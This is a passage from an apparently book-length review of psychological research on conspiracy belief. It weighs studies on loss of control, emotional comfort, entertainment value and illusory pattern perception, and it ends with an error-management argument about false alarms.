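None of these differences was statistically significant, and they did not all point in the same direction. Stojanov and colleagues combined the experiments, leaving out the second because its task had not lowered people's sense of control below the neutral level. The average effect was d = −0.03, meaning that people who had recalled a loss of control believed slightly less in conspiracies. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.20 to 0.13.

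A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Stojanov and colleagues therefore also calculated the probability that there was no effect given the data, starting from even odds. The probability was 60% in the first experiment and between 90% and 93% in the others. These figures favour the absence of an effect but do not establish it.

The later experiments addressed possible reasons why the earlier ones had not supported the hypothesis. Answering questions about control might restore a feeling of control, so experiment 3 left those questions out. Experiment 5 paired theories that people found equally believable. One theory in each pair involved someone who wanted control, such as governments that manipulate the weather, and the other did not, such as Bigfoot being a scientific experiment gone wrong. Losing control did not make the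 theories about people seeking control any more appealing. Experiment 6 tested whether people turn to conspiracy theories only when they cannot rely on the government. The averages differed slightly in the predicted direction, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

Van Elk and Lodder (2018) had already reported similar failures in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*. Across seven experiments, they found no overall evidence that a threat to control affected magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs or the detection of agents. They also reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis of experiments on threats to control and found strong signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. An average of published studies then overestimates the effect.

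The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Thomas Zeitzoff tested whether loss of control causes conspiracy belief among people in the Middle East and North Africa, using claims such as one that Jewish leaders are plotting to dominate the world. They preregistered their prediction (recorded it in advance). In a passage from their article quoted by Gelman (2018), they report that recalling a lack of control had no effect compared with either recalling control or doing no task. Oddly, in their survey data, people who reported feeling low control and people who reported feeling high control were both more likely to believe in conspiracies.

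Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, combined the published and unpublished experiments in a meta-analysis and found an overall effect of d = −0.05, which was not statistically significant. In a later article, the same researchers give the figure as 0.07, based on 45 effect sizes from 23 studies. Both figures are close to zero. About 78% of the studies used a recall task, according to PsyPost, but the result did not differ reliably by type of manipulation, comparison group or kind of participant. The 23 studies include the six experiments in the table, so the meta-analysis is not entirely independent confirmation of them.

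The predicted effect was more likely to appear when researchers asked about specific conspiracy theories than when they used general statements about secret plots. A specific theory can explain a specific misfortune, and a writing exercise should not easily change a general conspiracy mentality that developed over many years. But experiments 4 and 5 asked about specific theories and found no effect, so specific questions alone are not enough to produce it.

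The failures extend to the theory's claim about religion. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), including Kay, whose theory was being tested, examined whether losing control strengthens belief in a controlling God. Their study, *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had seen any results. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* (van Elk, 2022) reports that recalling a loss of control had no effect on this belief. People who felt less in control of their lives in general did believe more in a controlling God in the United States, but not in the Netherlands. The experimental result counts against the claim that people who lose control turn to outside sources of order, at least when they only spend a few minutes writing about a memory of losing control.

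Together, these results make effects as large as those reported in 2008 very unlikely. Stojanov and colleagues estimate that if the true effect were of average size for psychology, Whitson and Galinsky's first experiment would have had a 17% chance of detecting it, Van Prooijen and Acker's 22%, and Nyhan and Zeitzoff's, which found no effect, 88%.

### A referendum and a season of tornadoes

People who lose an important vote or live through a natural disaster have more reason to feel helpless than people who recall an old misfortune. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022), in *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, studied one such vote and one such disaster.

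Greece had objected to Macedonia's name for decades, and in September 2018 the Macedonian government held a referendum on an agreement to change it to North Macedonia. Opponents organised a boycott and celebrated a victory when turnout reached only 37%, below the 50% they thought would make the result count. But the referendum was advisory, and the country changed its name the following February.

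Stojanov and colleagues surveyed 116 people immediately after the referendum and again a year later. On a seven-point scale of general conspiracy belief, opponents of the new name rose from 5.19 to 5.48, while supporters barely changed, from 4.62 to 4.56. The difference between the two groups' changes was borderline statistically significant (p = .05), and it weakened slightly when the researchers accounted for education and emotional reactions.

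The article describes the rise among opponents as equivalent to d = 0.66, far larger than the average in laboratory experiments. The figure is that large partly because measuring the same people twice is more precise. Laboratory experiments calculate d from the spread of opinion between people, and by that measure the rise of 0.29 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The survey also had no question about control, so the researchers had to assume that the opponents felt they had lost it.

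For the tornado study, researchers surveyed 266 people on 1 June 2019, after more than 500 tornadoes had struck the American Midwest in May. They asked participants, most of whom were from the affected region, how badly the tornadoes had affected them, how much control they felt they had, and which conspiracy theories they believed. People who felt less control tended to believe more in conspiracy theories about the weather, such as the claim that an experiment in weather manipulation had caused the storms (r = −.33). The correlation was weaker for unrelated specific theories (−.15) and general suspicion (−.21).

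This pattern is what one would expect if people turn to theories that explain the particular thing threatening them. But loss of control can account for only a small part of it. How badly the tornadoes affected people correlated at .52 with their belief in weather conspiracies, and the correlations in the article imply that lower feelings of control explain only about 9% of this connection. The rest must have another explanation, perhaps fear or anger, or some people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents.

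Three months later, 61% of the participants answered the questions again. Their sense of control had recovered a little. Average belief in weather conspiracies had fallen from 2.06 to 1.96 on the seven-point scale, but this change could easily be chance. Most people had rejected these theories from the start. Still, people whose sense of control recovered more tended to lose more of their belief in weather conspiracies. Stojanov's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Conspiracy theory beliefs*, tentatively concludes that losing control can encourage conspiracy belief, but perhaps only if the threat is severe and people know of a conspiracy theory that explains it.

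### The New Zealand panel

In the largest study of the question, *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 55,269 New Zealanders in four annual surveys. The surveys began between 2019 and 2022, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants rated the statement that the official version of major world events "often hides the truth". In the first three surveys they also rated two statements about control, and 50,339 people provided data for that part of the analysis.

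Albath and colleagues used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within one person. Suppose Anna usually rates her control at 3 out of 7 and her agreement with the conspiracy statement at 5, while Ben usually gives 6 and 2. Anna reports less control and more suspicion than Ben in every survey, but this does not show that one leads to the other. Both could result from her upbringing, temperament or neighbourhood. The compensatory control hypothesis predicts that if Anna's control falls from 3 to 2, her suspicion a year later will be higher than her usual 5.

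An older panel model mixes these two comparisons, so its results can suggest that low control leads to suspicion merely because people like Anna are always low in control and high in suspicion. The newer model estimates each person's usual level on both measures, then tests whether a departure from one predicts a later departure from the other. A stable feature of Anna's life cannot produce that result because it is already part of her usual level, although a change such as losing her job still can.

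When people felt less in control than usual, their belief in conspiracies was slightly higher than usual a year later. The standardised effect was −.04, which is small even by the lenient benchmarks for this kind of model, where .03 counts as small and .07 as medium. A person whose sense of control fell by one point on the questionnaire would score about 0.05 points higher on conspiracy belief the following year. Higher conspiracy belief also preceded a slight loss of control, and this effect was about as large (−.05).

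The association between people's usual levels on the two measures was much stronger. Albath and colleagues report it as −0.41 in the questionnaire's own units, so it is not directly comparable with −.04. But even if usual levels on both measures had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a wide spread on a seven-point scale, the correlation would be about −.18.

Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues (2025), in *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, applied the same type of model to loneliness in two panels of about 1,500 people each. People who were lonelier on average believed more in conspiracies, but becoming lonelier than usual did not predict more belief later, and more belief did not predict loneliness. Loneliness therefore helps to identify believers, but the study found no sign that it causes belief. The New Zealand panel did show a slight effect over time for control, but that panel was large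 enough to detect effects that a panel of 1,500 would miss.

The New Zealand results for other needs did not match what a general theory of compensation would predict. A drop in people's sense of belonging preceded a barely detectable increase in suspicion, and changes in self-esteem made no difference. People who found their lives more meaningful than usual became slightly more suspicious the next year, although the theory would predict that they became less suspicious.

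### False, too weak or confounded

The simplest interpretation is that the hypothesis is false and the positive experiments were chance results from small samples. This is very probably right for the large, immediate effect that Whitson and Galinsky reported. A small effect is harder to rule out, and a rough calculation shows why.

In Stojanov and colleagues' first experiment, the recall task lowered people's reported sense of control by nearly 0.6 standard deviations. People who felt less in control believed more in conspiracies (r = −.24). Even if this correlation were entirely due to an effect of control on belief, the task should have raised belief by only 0.6 × 0.24, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The confidence interval for the combined experiments had an upper limit of 0.13, so they only just exclude an effect of that size and can't exclude one half as large. An experiment would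 need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14.

Defenders of the hypothesis can also argue, as Stojanov and colleagues themselves do in their article on the referendum and the tornadoes, that laboratory tasks are too weak. Participants can guess the purpose of a recall task and report less control because they think the researchers expect it. They can also cheer themselves up by remembering a time when they did have control. If so, the fall of 0.6 standard deviations overstates the loss of control they felt, and the experiments are weak evidence about someone who has lost a home.

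Weak laboratory tasks cannot explain the small effect in New Zealand, where people's sense of control rose and fell for real reasons. The surveys were a year apart, so they could have missed a reaction that lasted only days or weeks, and crude questions make any relationship harder to detect. Still, if the laboratory is the problem, effects should be larger outside it. So far the best candidates for such effects are a borderline result from 116 Macedonians and a modest link with conspiracy theories about the weather that few people believed.

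The correlation may also be real but mostly caused by something else. Stress, anxiety and paranoia could each reduce people's sense of control and make them more suspicious. So could an actual lack of power. A tenant whose landlord ignores every complaint has little control over an important part of life, and has also learned that people in charge can conceal things and get away with it. Such a tenant would feel powerless and distrust official accounts even if the feeling did not affect the distrust.

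Real powerlessness would explain why differences between people are so much larger than changes within them, since wealth, status and political influence usually change slowly. It would also explain why the recall task fails, because remembering a helpless moment does not make anyone less powerful. The New Zealand questionnaire fits this interpretation too. One of its two statements about control was "Other people have too much power or control over important parts of my life", and some of the people who agreed were presumably describing their circumstances accurately. The statement also resembles the idea that powerful people misuse their position, so part of the correlation may reflect the similarity of the questions.

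The direct evidence for this explanation is limited. In one experiment in *Free from conspiracies*, people who were led to see their society as very free believed less in conspiracies about vaccines and financial crises, and in conspiracies generally. The experiment changed their view of society without changing their actual freedom. Adamus, Šrol and colleagues (2025) surveyed 925 people three times for *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs*. They found that a sense of financial insecurity, an obvious form of powerlessness, tended to follow conspiracy belief rather than precede it. However, they measured how people judged their finances, and a suspicious person may come to see the same income as less secure.

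An actual lack of power and a lasting feeling of helplessness usually occur together, so their effects are difficult to separate. If the feeling matters, reassurance should reduce suspicion even when nothing else changes, but the experiments give little reason to expect that. If people's actual circumstances matter, suspicion may be partly a response to how officials behave. The Macedonian boycotters, for example, may have become more suspicious because they felt helpless, or because they saw their government go ahead after a vote they believed they had won.

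## Whether conspiracy theories comfort the people who believe them

The theory of compensatory control implies that people should feel better when they find a plot to blame. The popular version is that a world run by villains is easier to bear than one run by nobody. The article *Motivation for aggressive religious radicalization* sums up the theorists' position as "Even sinister order is preferable to chaos". Some scholars treat the benefit as a fact. *Searching for General Model of Conspiracy Theories*, for example, describes belief in a conspiracy theory as one way to lower anxiety and stress.

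The claim that conspiracy theories comfort believers could mean that people adopt a theory because it seems to promise relief, whether or not relief comes. If so, distress should lead to belief. It could also mean that believers get early relief, in which case they should feel better in the days or weeks after they accept a theory. Or it could mean that the benefit lasts as long as the belief, in which case believers should stay calmer than they would otherwise have been.

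### Whether distress leads to belief

Anxious people tend to believe more in conspiracy theories. Fox, Williams and Hill, in *Do stress, depression, and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories?*, cite a meta-analysis of 17 studies in which the average correlation was .19. They found only two experiments that tested whether anxiety causes this belief. In one, people waiting for an exam agreed more with conspiracy theories about Jews than a comparison group did, but it is unclear whether the researcher assigned people to the groups at random. In the other, writing about how the American financial crisis affected their lives made people slightly more suspicious of events in a made-up story.

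Fox and his colleagues therefore surveyed 970 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand every month from October 2022 to April 2023. They compared each person with his or her own usual level, as the New Zealand panel study of control did. They preregistered 15 hypotheses, and the data supported one: people who were more anxious than usual believed slightly more in conspiracy theories a month later. This is very weak evidence, because it was one result among 15 tests, and its p-value of .042 was no longer significant when the researchers calculated it more cautiously.

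The study also tested a prediction of van Prooijen's existential threat model, that distress leads people to believe a conspiracy theory only if they are thinking about a hostile group. The researchers asked participants whether they felt threatened by the Chinese government. According to the model, stress should have strengthened the belief that China released COVID-19 as a weapon mainly among those who said yes. The estimated effect of stress on that belief was .00 both for them and for everyone else.

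Luisa Liekefett, Oliver Christ and Julia Becker had found similar results in two German panel studies during the pandemic. In both studies, people who felt more anxious or more endangered than usual did not go on to believe more in conspiracies. In one of them, however, people who became more distressed by uncertainty believed slightly more in conspiracies four months later.

Anxiety and belief in conspiracy theories could also be correlated even if the theories promise no relief. *Motivation for aggressive religious radicalization* suggests that threats make people vigilant, so that they notice more sinister possibilities and experience the world as less orderly. An anxious person might then suspect a plot for the same reason that someone alone at night suspects a burglar, without feeling any better as a result.

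### How people feel after they read or accept a conspiracy theory

Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas ran experiments in which some participants read material arguing for conspiracy theories, for example about vaccines or climate change. According to Douglas and colleagues, reading such material immediately made people feel less autonomous and less in control. It also made them more uncertain and less inclined to vote or take part in party politics. These effects are the opposite of comfort, understandably, since the material told participants that powerful people were deceiving them.

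But reading a conspiracy theory is different from believing it. Douglas and colleagues point out that the participants were mostly students and members of survey panels who were neither disadvantaged nor much inclined to believe in plots. An article about a conspiracy could damage a reader's trust in the authorities, but someone who already feels cheated might be glad of an explanation. One experiment they describe supports the claim that conspiracy theories comfort people. Criticism of their society's legitimacy made people less satisfied with it, but not if they also read about conspiracy theories. They may have found it less disturbing to blame a few plotters than the whole system.

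Panel studies are more informative about actual believers. The table shows what followed when people believed more in conspiracies than they usually did.

| Panel | People in the first survey | Time between surveys | Feelings at the next survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, from March 2020 | 405 | Two weeks | More anxiety, more distress about uncertainty, a stronger sense of danger |
| Germany, from May 2020 | 1,012 | Four months | No reliable change |
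| Britain, Australia and New Zealand, from October 2022 | 970 | One month | No reliable change in anxiety, stress or depression |

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Liekefett wrote that in the two-week study, being more convinced of a conspiracy "actually made people feel worse". The design does not support such a definite causal claim. The surveys took place as Germany entered its first lockdown, and starting to read more alarming news could have made a person first more suspicious and then more anxious. The estimate for anxiety was also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from .08 to .65.

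The study by Fox and colleagues gives the clearest evidence against a lasting benefit. Its three estimates of the effect of belief on distress were between .05 and .07, meaning slightly more distress. The confidence intervals went no lower than −.03, which would be slight relief, and as high as about .15. In the New Zealand panel study of control, stronger belief preceded a slight loss of control. However, monthly or yearly surveys could easily miss relief that lasted a few days.

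### Evidence of early relief

Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?*, argue that earlier researchers overlooked a benefit of conspiracy beliefs because hardship makes people both more stressed and more likely to hold them. Similarly, people who take painkillers are often in more pain than people who don't, even though the pills work, so a fair test has to compare people with similar injuries.

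The researchers first surveyed 441 Americans in June 2020. Participants rated the claims that someone had released the coronavirus for dark purposes and that someone was exaggerating its danger to mislead the public. Belief in these claims barely correlated with stress (−.06). But among people with similar financial losses and levels of conspiracy mentality, those who scored one standard deviation higher on belief reported about a quarter of a standard deviation less stress.

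Evidence over time comes from a British panel of 712 people. Those who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories in the spring of 2020 were slightly more contented in July, on a combined measure of happiness, hope and satisfaction with life (a standardised effect of .14 after the same kind of adjustment). They did not have fewer symptoms of anxiety or depression, and by the following spring the link with contentment had disappeared (.03).

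This is some evidence for a temporary benefit, but there are other possible explanations. The analysis did not adjust for how contented people had been beforehand, and contented people may have taken the virus less seriously. The two British questions were whether the virus was no more dangerous than flu and whether a laboratory in Wuhan had developed it. Neither mentions a conspiracy, and the flu claim is reassuring with or without one. That reassurance cannot fully explain the result, though, because each question on its own gave much the same result.

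Granados Samayoa and colleagues also quote a former believer in QAnon, the theory that a cabal of child abusers secretly runs the world and that Donald Trump is fighting it. For about six weeks, this person's fears about COVID-19 and climate change vanished and "the world felt safe". Then the euphoria wore off and the person felt uneasy about the cabal. QAnon promised its followers that the plotters would soon face mass arrest, so the relief may have come from that hope rather than from the belief that villains were in charge.

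If belief brings hope without reducing fear, the British results are compatible with those of the other panels, which asked only about unpleasant feelings.

### Entertainment, purpose, blame and company

People pay to watch horror films that frighten them, and a conspiracy theory could be rewarding in the same way. *The entertainment value of conspiracy theories* (van Prooijen, Ligthart and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies that tested this idea. In the first, 300 people in Britain read an article about the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. One version described arson and a cover-up, the other an accident. Readers found the arson version more entertaining (3.42 against 2.72 on a five-point scale) and believed more strongly in a plot after reading it (2.84 against 1.72), although it also gave them more negative emotions. An experiment with 301 Americans about the death in jail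 of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had similar results, except that readers felt better after the version in which powerful people had murdered him.

Differences in entertainment statistically accounted for about a sixth of the difference in belief in the Notre-Dame experiment and about half in the Epstein one. These shares may be too high, because people probably find a story more interesting if they think it might be true. The entertainment scale was also rather broad. Its twelve adjectives included "mysterious", "important" and "frightening", which suit a secret crime better than an accident, regardless of how well the text is written.

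The third study directly varied how entertaining the text was. Five hundred Americans read about an election in an invented country, described in either emotional or bureaucratic language. Those who read the emotional version rated the likelihood of cheating and conspiracy at 2.48 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.01 for those who read the bureaucratic one. But the emotional version also described candidates who were angry with each other, and van Prooijen and colleagues concede that corruption may be more likely in such a hostile atmosphere.

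The last two studies surveyed people about sensation seeking, a taste for new and intense experiences. Sensation seekers believed more strongly in plots by their own managers (a standardised effect of .32 among 296 employees) and in well-known theories about events such as the moon landings (.18 among 410 people). Sensation seeking had no clear relationship with conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to suspect plots, in one survey and a weak relationship in the other. Excitement may therefore draw people to particular theories without making them more suspicious in general.

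There is less evidence for the other possible rewards. In *Psychological benefits of believing conspiracy theories* (2022), van Prooijen proposes that belief gives people a sense of meaning and purpose by letting them help uncover a mystery. *Irrational Beliefs about COVID-19*, a review of research from the pandemic, mentions the suggestion that people need a target for their anger and feel less helpless when they can blame someone. Both ideas are plausible, but people can enjoy having a purpose or someone to blame and still be frightened.

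Douglas and colleagues suggest that online groups such as the 9/11 Truth movement, which disputes the official account of the 2001 attacks, give their members a sense of belonging. Bertlich and colleagues did not find that people in their panels became less lonely as their belief in conspiracy theories grew, which would be expected if belief generally brought company. This is not a strong test, because most people who agree with a conspiracy theory in a survey never join a group. Researchers would need to follow people who join, and count the friends and relatives they lose as well as the friends they make.

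### Belief as a defence against reality

Psychodynamic theories, which descend from Freud's psychoanalysis, offer an older version of the claim that conspiracy theories comfort believers. In *Is it pathological to believe conspiracy theories?*, Bortolotti (2023) explains that, according to these theories, a person who can no longer cope with reality may adopt a belief that changes it into something easier to bear. The person may deny an unwelcome fact, separate the good side of someone from the bad, or turn a feeling of inadequacy into one of power. For instance, a man whose business failed during a lockdown might come to see himself as one of the few people resisting a plot rather than as a failure.

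Another proposed mechanism is projection, in which people attribute their own impulses to an enemy. Bortolotti describes a study in which Douglas and Sutton asked people whether scientists had created the AIDS virus, and whether they would have done so in the scientists' place. People who were more willing to conspire were more likely to believe that others had. This fits projection, but it also fits the ordinary habit of judging others by oneself, which requires no hidden conflict.

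Bortolotti notes that the psychodynamic approach is difficult to test in its general form. One reason is that the motive may be unconscious, so a believer's denial of being afraid is not evidence against the approach. The approach can also account for both calm and anxious believers, since the defence may be working in the first case and failing in the second.

A narrower claim is easier to test. *The Relationship between the Need for Closure and Coronavirus Fear* suggests that conspiracy belief can help people deny a threat. If so, believing that COVID-19 is a hoax should reduce fear of the disease, but believing that it is a weapon should not. In the larger German panel, belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories did not reliably raise or lower anxiety. Liekefett and her colleagues suggest that reassurance about the virus and fear of the plotters may have cancelled each other out. Their scale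 combined claims that the crisis was invented with claims that someone had spread the virus deliberately, so it could not separate the two effects.

### Whether an unmet need can explain a belief

A need can explain behaviour that fails to satisfy it. People keep scratching an itchy rash because scratching brings immediate relief, even though it later makes the rash worse. Van Prooijen similarly describes the benefits of conspiracy theories as short-term, a form of "instant gratification". *Conspiracy Theories*, an article on public health, describes a loop in which belief makes up for frustrated needs only temporarily and then frustrates them further. The existential threat model also contains a loop, but it doesn't include temporary relief.

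If people adopt conspiracy theories to relieve distress, the distress should come before the belief, and the belief should bring at least brief relief. The panel studies give little sign that distress comes first, and the evidence of relief is mainly a small, temporary difference in contentment. People might try a conspiracy theory because they mistakenly expect it to comfort them, but that would not explain why they keep believing it when the comfort doesn't come.

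The comparison with habits and pills also has a limit, because people don't usually keep or abandon a belief according to how it makes them feel. A patient who is told she has cancer gets no comfort from the diagnosis, but she believes it because the scan and the doctor's word seem convincing. Many people may likewise believe in a distressing conspiracy because the evidence seems good to them or because they heard about it from people they trust, and no hidden reward is needed to explain why they believe it.

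## Seeing intention and pattern in chance events

People who readily see order or purpose in accidents may take a coincidence as good evidence of a plot. Psychologists have studied three tendencies of this kind, and most conspiracy theories involve all of them.

Illusory pattern perception means seeing a meaningful pattern in random events, as when a gambler thinks a roulette wheel is due for red after a run of black. Agency detection means inferring that something with a mind and a purpose caused what one observes. A person alone at home who hears a creak and thinks someone is on the stairs has detected an agent, perhaps wrongly. The intentionality bias is a tendency to assume that people meant to do what they did. If a stranger steps on your foot in a crowd, you already know that a person did it, and the bias inclines you to think he did it on purpose. In November 2026, someone could have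 seen unrelated computer failures as a series, imagined a hidden attacker behind them, or assumed that the technicians who misconfigured a router in Arkansas did so deliberately.

### Assuming that acts are deliberate

The psychologist Evelyn Rosset argued in 2008 that people at first interpret every action as deliberate, even a sneeze, and correct themselves only with effort. If so, people who correct themselves less often should find plots more plausible than accidents. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) tested this with twelve ambiguous sentences from Rosset's research, such as "She kicked the dog" and "He set the house on fire". Psychology students wrote down what they imagined for each sentence and said whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident. They then answered a questionnaire about conspiracy theories.

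On average, the students imagined a deliberate act for seven or eight of the twelve sentences. Students who imagined deliberate acts more often tended to believe slightly more in conspiracies (r = .22). With 86 people in the analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .01 to .41, so the correlation could be negligible or fairly strong. Brotherton and French had excluded another 16 students, some of them for contradictory answers. For example, one participant pictured a man with a petrol can outside the burning house, "laughing maniacally", but classified the fire as an accident.

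A further study of 86 native English speakers gave a standardised effect of .19, which Brotherton and French regard as a successful replication. But this figure is adjusted for anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to animals and things. Judging from the published numbers, the unadjusted correlation was only about .13, too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size.

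The theory behind the test is also uncertain, since other researchers have failed at least once to reproduce Rosset's results. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, an article comparing conspiracy theories with delusions, notes that some studies link conspiracy belief only to anthropomorphism or agency detection, not to the intentionality bias itself.

### Minds in mountains and moving shapes

Anthropomorphism predicts conspiracy belief more strongly. Brotherton and French surveyed 83 students and found a correlation of .39. Researchers usually measure anthropomorphism with a questionnaire that includes questions such as how far a television set experiences emotions and whether the average mountain has free will.

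Douglas, Sutton and colleagues (2016), in *Someone is Pulling the Strings*, gave this questionnaire to 202 Americans and later to another 330. They also showed participants a 90-second film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in the 1940s. In the film, two triangles and a circle move around a box, and most viewers describe the shapes as if they were people chasing or fighting each other. Participants rated how conscious and purposeful the shapes seemed.

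Anthropomorphism correlated with conspiracy belief at .35 in the first survey and .41 in the second. For the film, the correlations were .17 and .22. The film is the better test of a quick, automatic perception, whereas people answer a question about mountains with a considered opinion. Some people who think that the wind has intentions may hold New Age beliefs, and Brotherton and French suggest that a general openness to unusual ideas could explain the stronger correlation for anthropomorphism. In the second survey, belief in the paranormal predicted conspiracy belief better than either measure (r = .52). After adjustment for paranormal belief and participants' backgrounds, the standardised effect was .17 for anthropomorphism and .09 for the film, and the film's effect was no longer statistically significant. Someone did plan every movement in the film, so seeing a purpose in it is hardly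 a mistake.

In the surveys, people with more education also believed less in conspiracy theories (r = −.21 across both samples). Douglas and colleagues propose that education helps people understand that things can happen without anyone intending them. Anthropomorphism statistically accounted for a small part of the link, but answers about the film did not. One step up in education, such as from secondary school to a bachelor's degree, corresponded through anthropomorphism to conspiracy belief about 0.05 points lower on a seven-point scale. These correlations do not show that education caused the difference.

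In *Something's Going on Here*, Hart and Graether (2018) compared agency detection with rival explanations for belief in conspiracy theories in two studies of 1,253 people. The clearest predictors were schizotypy, a belief that the world is dangerous, and a readiness to find deep meaning in impressive-sounding nonsense such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Hart and Graether conclude only that agency detection "might also play a role".

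### Patterns in random material

Whitson and Galinsky's experiments on lost control treated conspiracy theories as one kind of illusory pattern, but it was 2015 before researchers directly tested whether people who see other false patterns believe more in conspiracies. In the best-known test, van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, showed 264 Americans the results of 100 random coin tosses in ten series of ten. Participants rated each series from "completely random" to "completely determined". Random series contain longer runs than most people expect. About 22% of series of ten fair tosses contain five or more identical results in a row, as one series in the study did (HHHTTTTTHH). People who thought the tosses were less random believed more in well-known conspiracy theories, and in an invented one about the energy drink Red Bull.

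In another study, van Prooijen and colleagues showed some people chaotic paintings by Jackson Pollock and others geometric ones by Victor Vasarely. Conspiracy belief was related to seeing patterns in the Pollocks but not in the Vasarelys, which suggested that the link holds only for illusory patterns.

Other researchers have used similar tasks. In *Nothing Happens by Accident, or Does It?*, Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit (2015) asked people how random various strings of 12 Xs and Os were. In *The usual suspects*, Gligorić, Moreira da Silva and colleagues (2021) reused five of the Pollock paintings. In *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, Hartmann and Müller (2023) asked students whether grainy pictures contained a hidden object. They also ran a larger experiment with faces and houses, described in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*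 (Müller and Hartmann, 2023).

| Study | People | Task | Correlation with conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Prooijen and colleagues | 264 | Coin tosses | .37 (known theories), .44 (invented theory) |
| Van Prooijen and colleagues | About 100 | Pollock's paintings | .36, .31 |
| Van Prooijen and colleagues | About 100 | Vasarely's paintings | .00, .03 |
| Gligorić and colleagues | 354 | Pollock's paintings | .10 to .15 |
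| Hartmann and Müller | 278 | Grainy pictures with no object in them | .21 |
| Müller and Hartmann | 723 | Pure noise that might contain a face or house | No reliable link overall |
| Dieguez and colleagues | 447 in three studies | Strings of Xs and Os | No reliable link |

Dieguez and colleagues found no link with conspiracy belief even when the alternative to chance was malicious human interference. Participants were good at the task. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Coincidence or Conspiracy?*, they tended to rate XXXXXXXXXOOX as less random than XOOXOXOOOOXX. Van Prooijen and colleagues reply that some of the strings were far too regular to be random. People who recognise randomness well may also recognise order well, so a score that combines the two could hide a link with conspiracy belief. They add that many of the participants were students, who may be less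 prone to errors in judging randomness.

Careless answers could also explain some of the disagreement. Participants who click near the middle of every scale rate Pollock's paintings as more patterned than the average rating (2.7 out of 7) and Vasarely's as less patterned (5.8). They also appear slightly more credulous than average, because average belief was below the middle of the scale. A few such participants could create a positive correlation for Pollock and a zero or negative one for Vasarely, even if none of them saw an illusory pattern. Supernatural belief was negatively correlated with seeing patterns in Vasarely's paintings (−.31). Familiarity with the paintings, which very few people reported, was positively correlated with conspiracy belief (.38). Gligorić and colleagues removed 39 people who failed an attention check and found much weaker correlations, though their participants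 were also highly educated. Once they accounted for other predictors, such as narcissism and analytical thinking, seeing patterns in the paintings no longer predicted conspiracy belief.

Müller and Hartmann ran the most careful experiment. Each person judged 200 pictures, about half of them pure noise, so the researchers could distinguish people who saw things that weren't there from those who were good at finding faint images. They discarded two of the noise pictures that happened to contain something like facial features. People with a stronger conspiracy mentality made more false alarms only when three quarters of the pictures contained a face or a house. Even then, someone one standard deviation above average would have made less than one extra false alarm in 25 noise pictures.

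There is little experimental evidence that seeing patterns leads to conspiracy belief. Van Prooijen and colleagues told some people to search for patterns in coin tosses and told others that the tosses were random. The searchers saw clearer patterns (4.0 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale), but their belief in conspiracies was no stronger. The article reports an indirect effect, in which the instructions influenced perception and perception predicted belief. But such an effect would also appear if something else, such as carelessness, caused the correlation between perception and belief. The experiment had 223 participants, too few to rule out a small effect on belief, which could take around 3,000 to detect reliably.

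Believing in plots may also lead people to see more patterns, since it gives them a reason to look for connections. In another experiment, people read an article that either supported or rejected suspicions about government surveillance and the attacks of 11 September. Those who read the supportive article agreed more with statements such as "Many things that happen in the world are no coincidence" (4.7 against 4.4 out of 7).

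### When most alarms can be false

Seeing agents too often may still have been useful. Douglas and colleagues cite the psychologist Justin Barrett's argument that humans evolved among predators and enemies, so it was safer to suspect an agent too readily than to overlook one. Psychologists use the term "error management" for this kind of reasoning.

Suppose you hear a rustle in the grass, and p is the probability that a predator caused it. If you run and there is no predator, you pay F, the cost of a false alarm. If you stay and there is one, you pay M, the cost of a missed threat. The average cost of running is (1 − p) × F, and the average cost of staying is p × M. Running is therefore the better choice when

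p > F / (F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 99, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. Suppose the actual probability is 2%. Over 100 rustles, someone who always runs loses 98 to false alarms, while someone who never runs loses 2 × 99 = 198. Running is the right policy even though 98 of the 100 alarms are false.

This argument justifies taking precautions, but not believing that the threat is real. Running from a 2% chance of a predator is sensible, but anyone who concludes each time that there was a predator will nearly always be wrong.

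For theories about governments, the threshold is usually much higher than 1%, because false alarms can also do great harm. A person who wrongly thinks a vaccine is part of a plot may refuse it and fall seriously ill. Nero's accusation against the Christians led to many of their deaths. If F is 50 and M is 99, the threshold is 34%, and if F and M are equal, it is 50%. False alarms about governments also last longer. You can find out within seconds whether a predator is in the grass, but people may believe a false theory about a secret service for decades.

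Missing a real plot can be disastrous too, so how much evidence a person needs depends on what they plan to do. A reporter who looked into the Watergate burglary in 1972 risked little more than wasted time, so a small chance of a cover-up was enough to justify the work. Publicly accusing the president of a crime required much better evidence. A low standard of evidence can also suit the people who spread accusations and be bad for everyone else. A person who passes on a false rumour about a neighbour loses almost nothing, but the neighbour may lose friends or a job.

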